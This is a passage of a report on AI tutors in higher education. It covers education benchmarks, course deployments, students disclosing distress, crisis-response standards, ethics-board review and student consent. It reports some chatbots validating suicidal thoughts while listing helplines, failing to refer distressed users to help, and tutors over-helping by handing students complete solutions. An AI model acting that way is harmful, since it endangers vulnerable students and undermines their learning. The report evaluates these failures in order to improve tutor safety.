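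Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TeachArena, covers more of a teacher's job. In the first group of tasks, a model sees students' work or results and decides what a teacher should do next. In the second, it tutors a simulated student, played by another language model, and gets credit for the student's progress only when the student does the reasoning. In the third, it carries out an instructor's request on a mock course website, such as finding the topics a class did badly on, revising the right slides and then notifying the class. The scores of the 17 models run from 0 to 1:

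| Type of task | Tasks | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a teacher should do | 117 | 0.799 | 0.893 | 0.947 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Tutoring a simulated student | 100 | 0.683 | 0.747 | 0.773 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Carrying out work on a course website | 137 | 0.395 | 0.549 | 0.704 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Models were better at choosing a teaching move than at tutoring someone through a conversation, and those that did well at one did not always do well at the other. GPT-5.5 came fourth overall but sixteenth in tutoring, so a university that picks a backend model by its general ranking could easily pick a weak tutor.

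Chen and colleagues conclude that over-helpfulness is a practical problem for current tutors, though they infer this from the pattern of scores. One of their six types of simulated student cooperates but keeps asking for shortcuts and confirmation. Fifteen of the 17 models scored lowest with this type, and the average score was 0.702, compared with 0.757 for the other types. One would expect this pattern from models that help too readily, but the gap is modest and does not show how often they helped too much.

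Such a failure can be small. In the conversation that Chen and colleagues examine, the tutor calmed the anxious statistics student without confirming her answer and got her to count the true and false positives. She worked out the figure of one in six herself, but the tutor then explained what it meant when it should have given her the chance to do so.

The SafeTutors and TeachArena benchmarks don't test how a tutor answers a student in danger, so a good score on either is not evidence that a tutor can handle a disclosure of self-harm. SafeTutors does include emotional attachment as one of its 48 risks, and TeachArena does include students who are anxious about their work.

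### Replies in real courses

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, analysed 31 conversations with PeteChat, an AI tutor at Purdue University, recorded before they added its guardrails. The conversations came from a live programming course in autumn 2025 and contained 142 messages from students and 142 from the tutor. Students probed the tutor's limits in 13.4 per cent of their messages, and in 22 per cent of those in conversations about homework. They asked directly for an answer in another 7 per cent of all their messages.

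These percentages rest on very few messages (19 probes, 11 of them about homework), so they could be quite different in another class. Even without the guardrails, PeteChat gave a direct solution in only 4.2 per cent of its replies and offered hints first in 34.5 per cent. The team had already trained the model on Purdue's course materials, which may have made it behave more like a teaching assistant. But the hints seem to have had little effect, since Li, Tan and colleagues found no message in which a student visibly built on one.

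StudyChat, a public dataset from an introductory AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, comes closer to showing how a model behaves without instructions on how to teach. The tutor ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14,637 of the tutor's replies to 203 students by how much of the work each reply did. It classified 55.2 per cent as complete solutions, 40.3 per cent as explanations of an approach that the student still had to apply, and only 2.3 per cent as hints or prompts to think. The real share of complete solutions is probably higher, because the program that sorted the replies mistook solutions for explanations far more often than the reverse.

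These replies may not have harmed the students. The course allowed them to use AI on assignments, and they took their exams without it. After Lee and colleagues accounted for earlier marks and the kinds of questions students asked, the amount of help the tutor gave barely improved predictions of exam scores. But almost every student received a lot of help, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

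*AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor made by training a small model on past questions and answers from a calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Five experienced calculus instructors rated its answers to 150 student questions. They judged 75.3 per cent fully correct and another 12 per cent mostly correct, leaving about one in eight wrong. The errors were usually subtle, and the instructors worried that students working alone would miss them.

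In autumn 2025 the tutor began answering questions on the course's forum. The instructor reviewed each reply within 24 hours, approving 26.3 per cent unchanged, adding a comment to 27.6 per cent and deleting 44.7 per cent. Most of the deleted replies had no factual errors but were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant to ask. Checking only for accuracy would therefore have missed most of what this instructor objected to.

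When instructors review replies only after they are sent, a student can also act on a reply before the instructor removes it. Of the students surveyed, 39 per cent said they trusted the tutor enough to use its answers without always checking them. A day's delay is often tolerable for a wrong step in a proof, but it could be far too long if the student has written about suicide.

### What students tell chatbots

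Students sometimes bring personal problems to course tutors. In autumn 2024, first-year programming students at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest had a tutor called Ask ME on their course website. It covered the week's topic, deadlines and the system for submitting work, and could search the internet. Most of the 14,746 queries from 120 students concerned the course, but *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) also reports occasional messages about mental health and social problems. One student wrote, "I'm just lonely. Can you talk to me?" Another asked how to handle a racist person beside them.

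The article suggests that the tutor could be a source of emotional support. That goes well beyond the evidence, which is a few messages quoted without the tutor's replies. Students gave Ask ME high ratings, but their exchanges with it were mostly about programming and deadlines. The messages do show that some students will confide in software meant to teach them C#.

Student-support chatbots invite such messages more openly. City College of New York's chatbot, PowellMate, contacts students to ask how they are doing. The Colin Powell School's *AI Powered Chatbot PowellMate Increases Student Engagement* reports that 41 per cent of students reply and that advisers use the answers to find those who are struggling. This is the college's own account of its product, and it does not distinguish students with registration problems from those in danger.

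Evidence on students telling AI course tutors about self-harm or abuse is scarcer, and most surveys cover AI in general. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 2,020 Bath students surveyed had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Only 9.1 per cent of the students invited took part, and students interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

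A larger British survey, the Cibyl Student Mental Health Study, supports this. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of the survey's 4,637 students and recent graduates named a chatbot as somewhere they had turned when struggling. Nine described using AI to get through an acute crisis. The share who had talked to teaching staff about their mental health rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 16 per cent, although the mix of respondents has changed considerably. If students increasingly confide in teaching staff, it is reasonable to expect some to confide in an AI tutor that does part of the teaching.

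The survey also found that use of AI for mental health was highest among people with low mental health, no friends or poor friendships. This does not show that chatbots made them lonely, since lonely people have more reason to use one. Many used AI alongside other support, and 60 per cent preferred counselling in person, while 19 per cent preferred it online. Wonkhe also describes a trial in which texting a random fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting a supportive chatbot did not. Talking to an AI tutor may therefore comfort a lonely student for an evening without making them less lonely.

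### What the tutor should do

*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 test conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, sets out four requirements for a good reply to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The reply must recognise the distress, respond with suitable empathy, calm the situation without endorsing harm and connect the person to human help available where they are. Refusing to discuss the subject is therefore not enough. Models often recognise the distress but do not point the person to help. Even the strongest model failed to do so in 15.9 per cent of the conversations in which it had recognised the distress.

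For a course tutor, this means stopping the lesson. If a student writes about suicide while debugging, the tutor should acknowledge what the student wrote, explain how to directly reach someone who can help at that hour, and return to the code only if the student does. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) lists the main mistakes AI therapy tools make here: dismissing suicidal thoughts, offering false reassurance, giving incorrect crisis contacts and failing to escalate.

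It is harder to decide whether a tutor should also ask students directly about suicidal intent. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* notes that asking about suicide in a clinical setting does not plant the idea and may reduce it. But a clinician can act on the answer, while a tutor needs somewhere to send a student who says yes, even at night. Partnership on AI (2026), which develops guidance with AI companies and other organisations, finds that the industry does not agree on how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond to them. Course teams should decide with their counselling service whether the tutor will ask before they open it to students.

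Other disclosures need different replies. A student who is only lonely may feel brushed off by a crisis number and would be better helped by the name of a study group or a person to talk to. A student who discloses abuse needs to know where to report it, and the report must not go through the instructor if the complaint is about the instructor. The tutor should always be accurate about who can read the conversation, and it should never claim to have alerted someone when nobody will see the message.

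The nearest official standards are for schools. In January 2026, the Department for Education added sections on mental health and emotional development to *Generative AI*, its product safety standards for England. Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* explains that products should detect signs of distress, including negative emotional cues in what pupils write or do. Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* reports that they should also pass concerns to the school's safeguarding lead. The standards also address emotional reliance, and Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) describes limits on how long pupils use a tool and on language that makes it seem to have a will of its own.

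Kira Learning's *AI Companion*, a help page for a school product, explains that if a student writes about being hurt or intending self-harm, the class teacher receives the student's name and words. A university cannot simply copy this, because most of its students are adults and the private message would go to the person who grades them.

### Why general safeguards may not fit

Large suppliers train their models to respond to suicidal users, but how a course's tutor responds depends on which model it uses. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers gave several chatbots the same opening disclosure from a simulated teenage girl. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. Grok 4.3 supplied crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts, so its reply would have passed a check that only looked for a helpline number.

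The same model can also respond unevenly to different disclosures. In Sentio's tests, a chatbot's first reply acknowledged the risk an estimated 85 per cent of the time when a user disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only an estimated 27 per cent of the time when the disclosure was of past suicidal thoughts. Only 41 per cent of replies named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

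Even a good general reply may send a student to the wrong place. UT Austin's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Counseling and Mental Health Support* lists a 24-hour crisis line run by the university's counselling centre, as well as the national 988 line. A general chatbot can probably give the national number, but its campus number may be missing or out of date. The course team can put the right contacts in the system prompt, as long as someone keeps them current.

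Instructions that suit teaching can harm students who disclose distress. A tutor told to answer questions with questions may respond to despair with another question. SENSAI's system prompt directs learners to the Discord forum in cases of doubt, which is sensible for a compiler error but not for a disclosure of abuse. At EPFL, the tutor answers on a forum that classmates can read. Programmers also routinely talk about "killing" processes, so a crude filter could cause the opposite problem by answering an ordinary question with a crisis message.

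### Whether a narrow prompt keeps a tutor out of it

A system prompt that limits the tutor to discussing the course gives students less reason to treat it as a companion and probably reduces idle conversation. But it controls only the tutor's replies, so students can still type whatever they like. In PeteChat's log, 10.6 per cent of student messages were off-task, even though the tutor served a single programming course.

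Ask ME is only a partial test of the claim, because its designers deliberately let the backend model answer from its general knowledge when a query did not match the course materials. Its logs show that a course setting does not stop students from disclosing personal problems. They do not show whether a stricter prompt would have discouraged the lonely student, or how the tutor would have replied under one.

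If the strict prompt works as written, the reply may be worse. A student who mentions self-harm would be told that the tutor can only help with calculus, which is the kind of dismissal clinicians warn against. PeteChat's designers added a filter for "inappropriate or non-academic queries", which could also block a request for help unless it makes an exception for such requests.

Messages that mix coursework and distress are the hardest to keep out. A student who writes "I haven't slept for three days, my loop still doesn't end and I can't see the point of being here" is asking about a loop, but may also be in serious distress. EPFL's tutor sorts questions into types, such as requests for a hint, and uses a different prompt for each. Any system that gives each message a single type may classify this one as debugging and answer only the question about the loop.

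MagicSchool keeps conversations on learning tasks and also monitors them for early signs of "boundary drift", according to its *Student companionship and responsible AI in schools*. Strict limits may push students towards chatbots the university does not control. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with 132 programming students, 23 per cent of those whose tutor could see the problem and answered with guiding questions turned to another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 per cent in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and the students wanted help with code, so the result is only weak evidence of what a student in distress might do.

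A narrow prompt therefore needs a written exception for distress and abuse that includes campus contacts. Course staff can test that exception before students arrive by sending the finished tutor scripted disclosures. Some should be included in homework questions, and some should come late in a long conversation, because SafeTutors found that models that had looked safe began to fail there.

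## When a course tool needs ethics review

Whether a university's ethics board reviews an AI tutor depends mainly on whether someone plans to do research with it, and much less on the risk it poses to students.

### Research, teaching and trying things out

In the United States, the main rule is 45 CFR 46, a federal regulation whose core is known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that should hold beyond the course or university studied. Research involves "human subjects" if the investigator studies information obtained by interacting with living people or changing their surroundings for the study, or uses private information that identifies them. An instructor who gives an AI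 tutor to some sections and compares exam marks to find out whether such tutors work is therefore doing research on human subjects.

An instructor who reads an AI tutor's logs to see which topic to explain again is just teaching. A department that tracks how many questions its tutor leaves unanswered, and adjusts the tutor in response, is doing quality improvement. A university that tries out software to decide whether to buy it is running a product pilot. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1* explains that quality improvement and programme evaluation don't need a review board's approval unless they are designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a pilot.

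Research differs from quality improvement in its purpose, which can be hard to establish. HHS advises, in guidance on quality improvement that draws its examples from health care, that a plan to publish does not settle whether a project is research. People publish accounts of work that is not research, and a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. Introducing an untested intervention partly to gather evidence on how well it works may well be research. Many AI tutors are new enough that a team planning to measure the results of one should ask the ethics board first.

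The same guidance leaves a loophole for old logs. A study does not involve human subjects if the investigators cannot readily identify anyone in the data and did not collect it from people for research. A university could run a tutor for two years, remove the names from the logs and give them to researchers without review. But a student who has mentioned a home town, an illness and a part-time job may be easy to recognise without a name.

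### The exemption for normal educational practices

Much research on teaching is exempt from most of the US rule. The exemption in section 46.104(d)(1) covers research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings. The practices must be unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their instructors. According to HHS, the exemption covers most research that compares teaching techniques or curricula.

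Universities interpret "normal" differently. The University of Michigan's *Tip Sheet* (2024) counts innovative teaching methods and computer software as normal practices. Its examples of exempt studies include one on "clickers", the handsets students use to answer questions in class. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) refers to established teaching methods. AI tutors are hard to call established while trials still give conflicting results on whether they help, so the same study could be exempt at Michigan but not at Fresno State.

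The condition about students' opportunity to learn should matter more. An optional tutor leaves the lectures, readings and office hours in place, so even a poor one does little to reduce that opportunity. If a tutor replaces the lecture, as in Bangalore, students may not learn the required content. Even for an optional tutor, a board could reasonably ask why the team expects a better result than Maryland's.

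Tutor logs also raise two problems that clickers don't. The University of Michigan's online system usually grants this exemption automatically, but not when researchers use student records protected by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal privacy law. Those records include identifiable interactions with online learning systems, so a person must review the application. The university also excludes research that collects information about students' mental health. A team studying how students debug code may find such information in the logs without meaning to collect it, as the messages from lonely students in Budapest showed.

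*Ken Utilization Layer* (2025) describes an AI learning tool that 38 students used in two graduate courses at Harvard Medical School. An ethics board ruled the study exempt on 6 January 2025, three weeks before the courses began, and required no further review.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the other study, which took place in an introductory economics course with 354 students. Their tool, FeedbackWriter, suggests essay comments to teaching assistants, who decide what the students see. The ethics board and the university's data stewards approved its deployment as "educational-exempt". Students could keep their data out of the study, but they could not opt out of the AI-assisted feedback, because the instructors had adopted the tool as part of their teaching.

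The US rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, but universities often apply similar standards to other research. Li and colleagues had no federal funding for their trial, but they obtained ethical approval for all 19 universities, 11 of them through the University of Michigan's board.

### Cases on both sides of the line

Britain has no general statute on non-medical research with people. Universities set their own policies, and funders can make ethics review a condition of their grants. There is no national exemption for normal educational practices, so even a small study of teaching may need ethics approval.

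For *Understanding AI-Driven Teaching and Learning in On Distance Learning (ODL)*, Mwaanga and Ivanov (2024) interviewed people involved in a University of London pilot of Walter, an AI "study buddy" that the company Noodle Factory supplied for the university's law programmes. Delays in ethics clearance and trouble finding interviewees forced them to change their timetable and methods, and they recommend a faster clearance process. In the United States, interviews with adults about a study aid would probably have been exempt under a separate category.

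The ethics clearance was for the eight interviews, which had to wait for it. The tutor was already running by then, as its pilot had begun before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, well before the research project started in 2023. The tutor probably posed the greater risk to students' privacy, because Walter's dashboard let teaching staff look up users' names and private email addresses.

It is harder to say whether the Bangalore course needed ethics review. In October 2025, during the term, Simmhan and Kulkarni published early findings and wrote that a more detailed study was awaiting ethics approval. The early article already includes measurements of students. From one week of the course to a later one, the median share of subtopics students discussed with the agent fell from 52.5 to 31.0 per cent, while the depth of discussion rose from 1.33 to 2.06 on the three-point scale. The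 students had consented, and the researchers anonymised the logs before analysing them.

Simmhan and Kulkarni measured students' behaviour as a step towards a template for other courses, which looks like research under the American definition. Teaching the course was not research, and an article that only described its design might not have been either. The case shows how early research can begin, but it is not evidence that anyone broke a rule, because the American definition does not bind an Indian institute. A more cautious team might seek approval before the course starts, even for an article without student data. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) describes a teaching and assessment project at the University of Sydney that the university's Human Research Ethics Committee had approved, although the article analyses no data on individual students.

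MAIC, the simulated classroom at Tsinghua University, was clearly research. Yu and colleagues recruited volunteers, gave them questionnaires and tests, and interviewed some of them about how they learned. They cite approval from the university's Science and Technology Ethics Committee (number THU-04-2024-56), obtained before the three-month study. The number is evidence of a review, but not of what the committee required. The article also describes safeguards such as encryption, anonymised records and expert checks on generated content, which may have been conditions of the approval or the team's own choices.

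A tutor bought as ordinary teaching software may get no ethics review at all. Suppose a department buys a statistics tutor, switches it on for 600 students and counts log-ins to decide whether to renew the licence. The department isn't trying to learn anything general, so no ethics board needs to see the plan. If a lecturer instead gives the tutor to half of those students and compares exam marks to find out whether such tutors work, that is research and calls for a board's attention, even though it exposes half as many students to the tutor.

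### What an approval fixes and leaves open

An approval permits a study to go ahead as its plan describes. Under the US rule, a board reviewing a study that is not exempt must be satisfied that the design keeps risks low and that they are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It also considers how the researchers will choose participants, obtain consent and protect confidential data. For a tutor, the plan would usually settle the matters in the second column:

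| Matter | What the plan usually states | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the study will answer | Later uses of the tutor and its logs |
| Data collected | Chats, marks and surveys, and how researchers will remove names | Personal matters that students type unprompted |
| Who sees it | The research team, and in what form | What the instructor reads for teaching |
| Recipients | Companies and other universities that get the data | How long each keeps its copy |
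| Risks | Foreseeable harm from taking part | Harm from a tutor that students would have anyway |
| Model and supplier | The product, if the plan names it | The exact version, the system prompt and later changes |

The limit on risks is the most important. HHS directs boards to consider only the risks and benefits that result from the research, not those of treatments people would receive without it. If a course would use the tutor anyway, a board can by the same reasoning consider only the risks of collecting and studying the data. In Arizona, students outside the study had access to the same tutor. Tompkins and colleagues acknowledge that introducing a tutor into a required course could affect how students learn, and they do not assume the effect is positive. Arizona State's board approved their procedures, but that approval does not show that SENSAI was good for the class.

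An ethics board has more reason to examine the tutor itself when the researchers decide who gets it. In the trial at 19 universities, the ethics protocol required instructors to test their AI tools carefully before students could use them. The instructor who withheld a tool because it gave inaccurate answers was following that requirement.

Researchers must also report planned changes to the board and wait for approval, unless a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. Replacing the backend model may require approval, depending partly on what the study plan specified. An exempt study gets no continuing review, so the board may never learn how the tutor changed after the first week of term. The University of Michigan reminds researchers that they must still follow accepted ethical principles in exempt studies.

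### Should a board review every tutor?

These gaps are the basis of an argument that ethics boards should review every AI tutor, including those not used in research. The argument assumes that tutors can harm students even when no one is studying them, that students cannot easily protect themselves, that review before launch would prevent some of the harm, and that an ethics board is the right body to conduct that review.

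AI tutors can certainly harm individual students, though it is much less certain that they reduce learning on average. A false explanation misleads a student just as much whether or not that student is part of a study. Students can protect themselves much more easily from a supplementary tutor like SENSAI, which they can stop using, than from one that replaces the lecture.

There is less evidence that review would prevent harm. The best example is the tool withheld in the larger trial, but the instructor found that problem by testing, and a board reading a written plan would probably have missed it. Some failures appear only late in a long conversation, and no consent form or data plan would reveal them. Requiring tests seems more useful than requiring paperwork, and a university can require tests without an ethics board.

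Critics can also reply that ethics boards exist to protect research subjects. A university could have its board review teaching tools too, but the board's usual method would suit them poorly. Boards weigh a study's risks partly against the value of the knowledge it may produce, and a tutor bought for teaching may produce none. Members chosen to judge research may also know little about how a calculus course works.

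Delay is a more practical objection. Courses start on fixed dates, so a decision that comes two weeks late can postpone the tool by a whole term. The Harvard ruling came in time, but it granted an exemption without a full review of the tool.

The last objection is that review would burden course tutors that are weaker than the chatbots students already use. Students can use ChatGPT without a committee's permission, so delaying a more limited tutor for months would not protect them from ChatGPT and might send more of them to it. This is a strong objection to lengthy review of optional tutors. It is much weaker when a university requires students to use the tutor, ties it to their grades or captures their files, because a private ChatGPT account imposes none of these things. This supports some check before launch, with more scrutiny where students depend more on the tutor, but not sending every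 tutor to an ethics board.

### Review outside the ethics board

Universities already have committees that oversee courses. Simmhan and Kulkarni thank the curriculum committees of their department and institute for supporting the AI-taught course, but that support doesn't show that the committees checked its safety. A curriculum committee can judge whether a tutor suits the course, but it would need help with privacy and student welfare, so it could form a small panel with a data steward, someone from the counselling service and a student.

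Ethics boards are a useful model for the panel's membership. The US rule requires each board to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. A member with a conflicting interest may provide information but may not take part in the review. A similar rule for AI tutors would prevent instructors from approving tutors they had built.

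The panel could match its scrutiny to the risk to students. A short form covering data and emergency contacts might be enough for a chatbot that only answers questions about deadlines. If a tutor delivers required content, affects grades or reads students' files, the panel should see test results from the finished system, including long conversations and scripted disclosures of distress, and be able to postpone the launch. If the course team later decides to study the tutor, the research plan would still go to the ethics board, which could use the panel's test results.

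## Consent and the freedom to refuse

A university panel can approve a tutor for launch, but students still have to decide whether to use it and how their messages may be used. A single "I agree" button often covers several of these decisions.

### Five separate permissions

| Permission | What the student agrees to | What a student who refuses should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Learning with the tutor | Another way to do the work, at no cost in marks |
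| Logging | The course storing their messages and the tutor's replies | The tutor, if it can run without a stored log |
| Study | Researchers analysing the log, often together with marks | The tutor, on the same terms as everyone else |
| Training | Someone using the messages to adjust a language model | The tutor and, if they want it, a place in the study |
| Publication | Outsiders reading or downloading the records | All of the above |

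Researchers usually use "research consent" to mean permission to study the log. This does not imply permission to train a model or to publish.

When asked separately, some students agree to share their conversations with an AI tutor but not their assignments. In *The StudyChat Dataset*, McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025) report that 203 of the 295 students in their AI course at Amherst let them record and study their conversations with the tutor, and 158 of those students also agreed to share their assignments. With a single question covering both, the researchers would have either taken assignments from the other 45 students without their agreement or lost those students' conversations. Students who refused altogether had the same tutor, and the researchers collected nothing from them.

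Publishing student conversations goes further than studying them, because nobody can control what outsiders do with a file they have downloaded. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyses conversations from five sets of student data, all collected with research consent. Only StudyChat is public; the other four are closed because of ethics and privacy rules. Before releasing StudyChat, McNichols and colleagues removed 6,413 possible identifiers. Many were in error messages that students had pasted in, which can contain an account name. They acknowledge that their method may have missed some identifiers.

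### Consent from someone who needs a grade

Consent is valid only if the student has the relevant facts, understands them, chooses freely and can withdraw later. An instructor's power over grades makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

Students usually learn about a tutor from the instructor who wants them to use it, and at a time when they have other things to read. *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Monash University in Australia in which postgraduates wrote a project proposal on FLoRA, a platform with a built-in chatbot. They learned about the study from a notice on the course site, another in class and an emailed statement. The statement set out what data the researchers would collect, the risks and how to opt out. But it came in the same email as their login details, so a student with an assignment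 to start had good reason to skip it.

Even a student who reads the statement may not understand it. In a survey of 926 students at the University of Zurich, fewer than one in ten rated their knowledge of privacy and data protection as advanced (Martínez Moreno, Christen and Bernstein, 2026, *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?*). Students could ask for an explanation, but in a course they may have to reveal their doubts to the person who wants their data.

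An instructor's power over grades strains free choice more than any other condition of consent. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) quotes an engineering student in India who deferred to professors because "the professor is the one giving me the marks". When AI solved a problem in an unexpected way, another student had it redo the answer in the professor's preferred format, even if that was less efficient. These students were talking about coursework and exams, not research, but someone who changes a working solution to please a marker may well agree to join a study for the same reason.

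Instructors commonly promise that refusal will not affect grades, but students cannot check this. Some researchers have reduced the instructor's power instead. The lead researcher in *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) taught neither of the courses in the study, although a co-author had been a teaching assistant early on. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes an extra class held after grading had finished. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers recruited 36 undergraduates with campus flyers and paid them up to $20 for their ChatGPT histories.

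These methods limit what researchers can learn. Students may use AI differently once their marks are safe, and flyers attract few people. A study of a tutor in normal use has to recruit students while they are still being graded. The best way to protect them is probably to keep instructors from seeing who consented until they have submitted final grades.

Withdrawal raises the same problem later in the term, when a student may have more to lose. Monash students could withdraw by writing to the research team's own email address, even after publication, and the team would delete their records and update the public dataset. The team could do this only if it could still identify each student, so it kept a secure file linking each one to a random code.

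*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026), which is not about an AI tutor, offers a weaker right to withdraw. The researchers review each withdrawal request and decide what to remove while keeping the dataset coherent, so a student cannot know beforehand how much of their data will remain.

### SENSAI's consent procedure

The Arizona study of SENSAI contains two accounts of what students had to accept. In the methods section, Tompkins and colleagues write that students had to consent to the collection and analysis of their conversation logs before using the tutor, and that those who opted out of the tutor kept the other course resources. In the ethics appendix, they write that students who did not consent to join the study could use the same tutor, and that the researchers collected no research data from these students.

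The difference matters to a student who wanted help but did not want researchers to read the conversation. According to the methods section, that student had to accept the analysis or do without the tutor, but according to the appendix, they could refuse and still use it. The article does not reconcile the two statements, so it is unclear which choice students had. It is also unclear whether the platform kept an ordinary log of students outside the study, since "no research data" could be true whether or not it did.

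The end-of-semester survey had its own consent form, which let the researchers link a student's answers to their conversations and course performance. According to the appendix, the researchers asked for this consent after students had submitted the survey. An advantage of asking this late is that students knew what they had typed to the tutor during the term and didn't have to guess in advance.

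The study included only students who agreed both times, completed the survey and had used the tutor at least once. The 411 enrolled students who were left out therefore did not all refuse. Some may never have opened the tutor, and others may have skipped the survey.

Students earned 1 per cent extra credit for completing the survey, whether or not they let the researchers use their answers. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026), a survey at one Canadian and one South Korean university, also kept its small participation bonus separate from consent. This is a sensible rule, but 1 per cent can decide a letter grade, and a student who needed the credit still had to answer the questions. A short task worth the same credit would have given these students another way to earn it.

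### Refusing the research and refusing the tutor

*INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 900 students a semester, where students decided separately whether to use an AI tutor and whether to take part in research. When they submitted code to an autograder, a program that tests it automatically, they could choose to get feedback from the tutor as well. Those who did then chose whether to let researchers use their data, and they got the feedback even if they refused.

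However, "research" covered a broad range of uses. The researchers trained four openly available language models on consenting students' code to imitate students, including their mistakes. Such models can serve as simulated students for testing AI tutors. To prepare the training material, the researchers had GPT-5 infer from each code revision what the student had understood and felt, then write the student's supposed thoughts in the first person.

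*ParaStudent* (2025), an earlier project, used data from the same course under the same ethics protocol, so students' answers to one question applied to both projects. The Berkeley team had also arranged for its model suppliers not to keep the data or train on it. Students who heard this could easily have concluded that nobody would train a model on their code. A separate question about training would have prevented that misunderstanding.

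At Tufts University, students in one course could refuse to use an AI tutor. The university's *A Course about the Big Bang Gets Its Own AI Tutor* describes the tutor, a chatbot that Andrew West built for the interdisciplinary course Big Bang to Humankind in spring 2026. It set practice questions that became harder as the student improved. Students could decline to use AI on ethical or pedagogical grounds and still get full credit if they explained their reasoning. Fourteen students declined, for reasons that ranged from environmental impact to dependence on AI.

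Of the 94 students in the class, 80 used the chatbot at least once. Apparently nobody simply ignored it, whereas most students at Maryland ignored theirs. One exam question also required students to use AI. West had chosen a question that the chatbot would get wrong, and many students trusted its answer. The article does not explain what the 14 students who never used the chatbot did about that question, and an opt-out that does not cover the exam is of little use. One of the university's chatbots drafted the article and staff edited it, so it is better evidence of the policy than of how students experienced it.

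### Having to give a reason

A student who declines AI at Tufts is asking to be excused from part of the course, much like a student who asks for a different assignment. Requiring a short explanation discourages students who only want less work and helps the instructor learn what is wrong with the tool. Thinking through an objection to AI may be as educational as using it. About 15 per cent of the class opted out despite the requirement.

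That figure does not count students who wanted to opt out but used the chatbot because that was easier than explaining. Only students who refuse the tutor have to explain their choice, and some reasons are private, such as a religious belief or a fear of typing something about an illness. A student who refuses because they distrust the instructor would have to tell the instructor so or invent another reason.

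An instructor can also argue with a student's reason for refusing. East Tennessee State University's *Student Resistance to Using AI* advises instructors to praise students' concern about overusing AI and suggests pointing out that Google and Amazon already build AI summaries into their sites. The approach is friendly, but a student who hears this argument from the person grading them may take it as a request to give in. George Washington University strongly recommends respecting an ethical objection and providing an alternative.

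Some colleges leave students to negotiate alternatives to using AI. College of Western Idaho's *What If I Don't Use Generative AI?*, part of a textbook, tells them to ask early whether they can do other assignments. It adds that some instructors give these students sample chatbot conversations to discuss. This is a good alternative because students can learn to criticise the tool without sending it anything. But if students have to ask for an alternative, the confident ones are more likely to get it.

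An instructor can reasonably ask students for a reason when refusal changes their coursework, but wouldn't need to if a standard alternative were open to everyone. Students could submit any reasons anonymously. But a student who only keeps their log out of a study still does all the work of the course, so they don't need to justify refusing.

### What students want

The Zurich survey asked about an imaginary "AI Buddy" that would help students throughout their degree. Students could select everyone who should have access to their data:

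| Who would have access | Students in favour |
|---|---|
| The student | 91.4% |
| The team developing the tool | 69.3% |
| Researchers, for academic purposes | 57.1% |
| University officials, for administration | 38.7% |
| University officials, for assessment | 23.2% |
| Companies under contract, for research | 19.7% |
| External companies | 5.0% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the use of most course tutors, which rely on an outside supplier. Students may not have thought of the supplier when they answered, which is a reason to name it in a consent form. While 80.0 per cent of students would share their academic schedule, only 52.5 per cent would share their academic records and 8.7 per cent "trace data". FLoRA, the Monash platform, recorded mouse movements and keystrokes, which seem to be trace data.

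Younger students make a similar distinction. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 Chinese secondary-school students about AI tutors for mathematics. Most (74.5 per cent) would let a tutor use the steps in their solutions, but only 34.8 per cent would let it use data on whether they were paying attention.

Both surveys asked about imagined tools, and people often accept in practice what they reject in a questionnaire. The Zurich students were volunteers who made up about 3 per cent of the student body. They answered in April 2024, when fewer students would have used a course tutor. Some students may not have thought much about the risks. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), only five participants explicitly called identifying information sensitive, though others may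 have thought this too obvious to mention.

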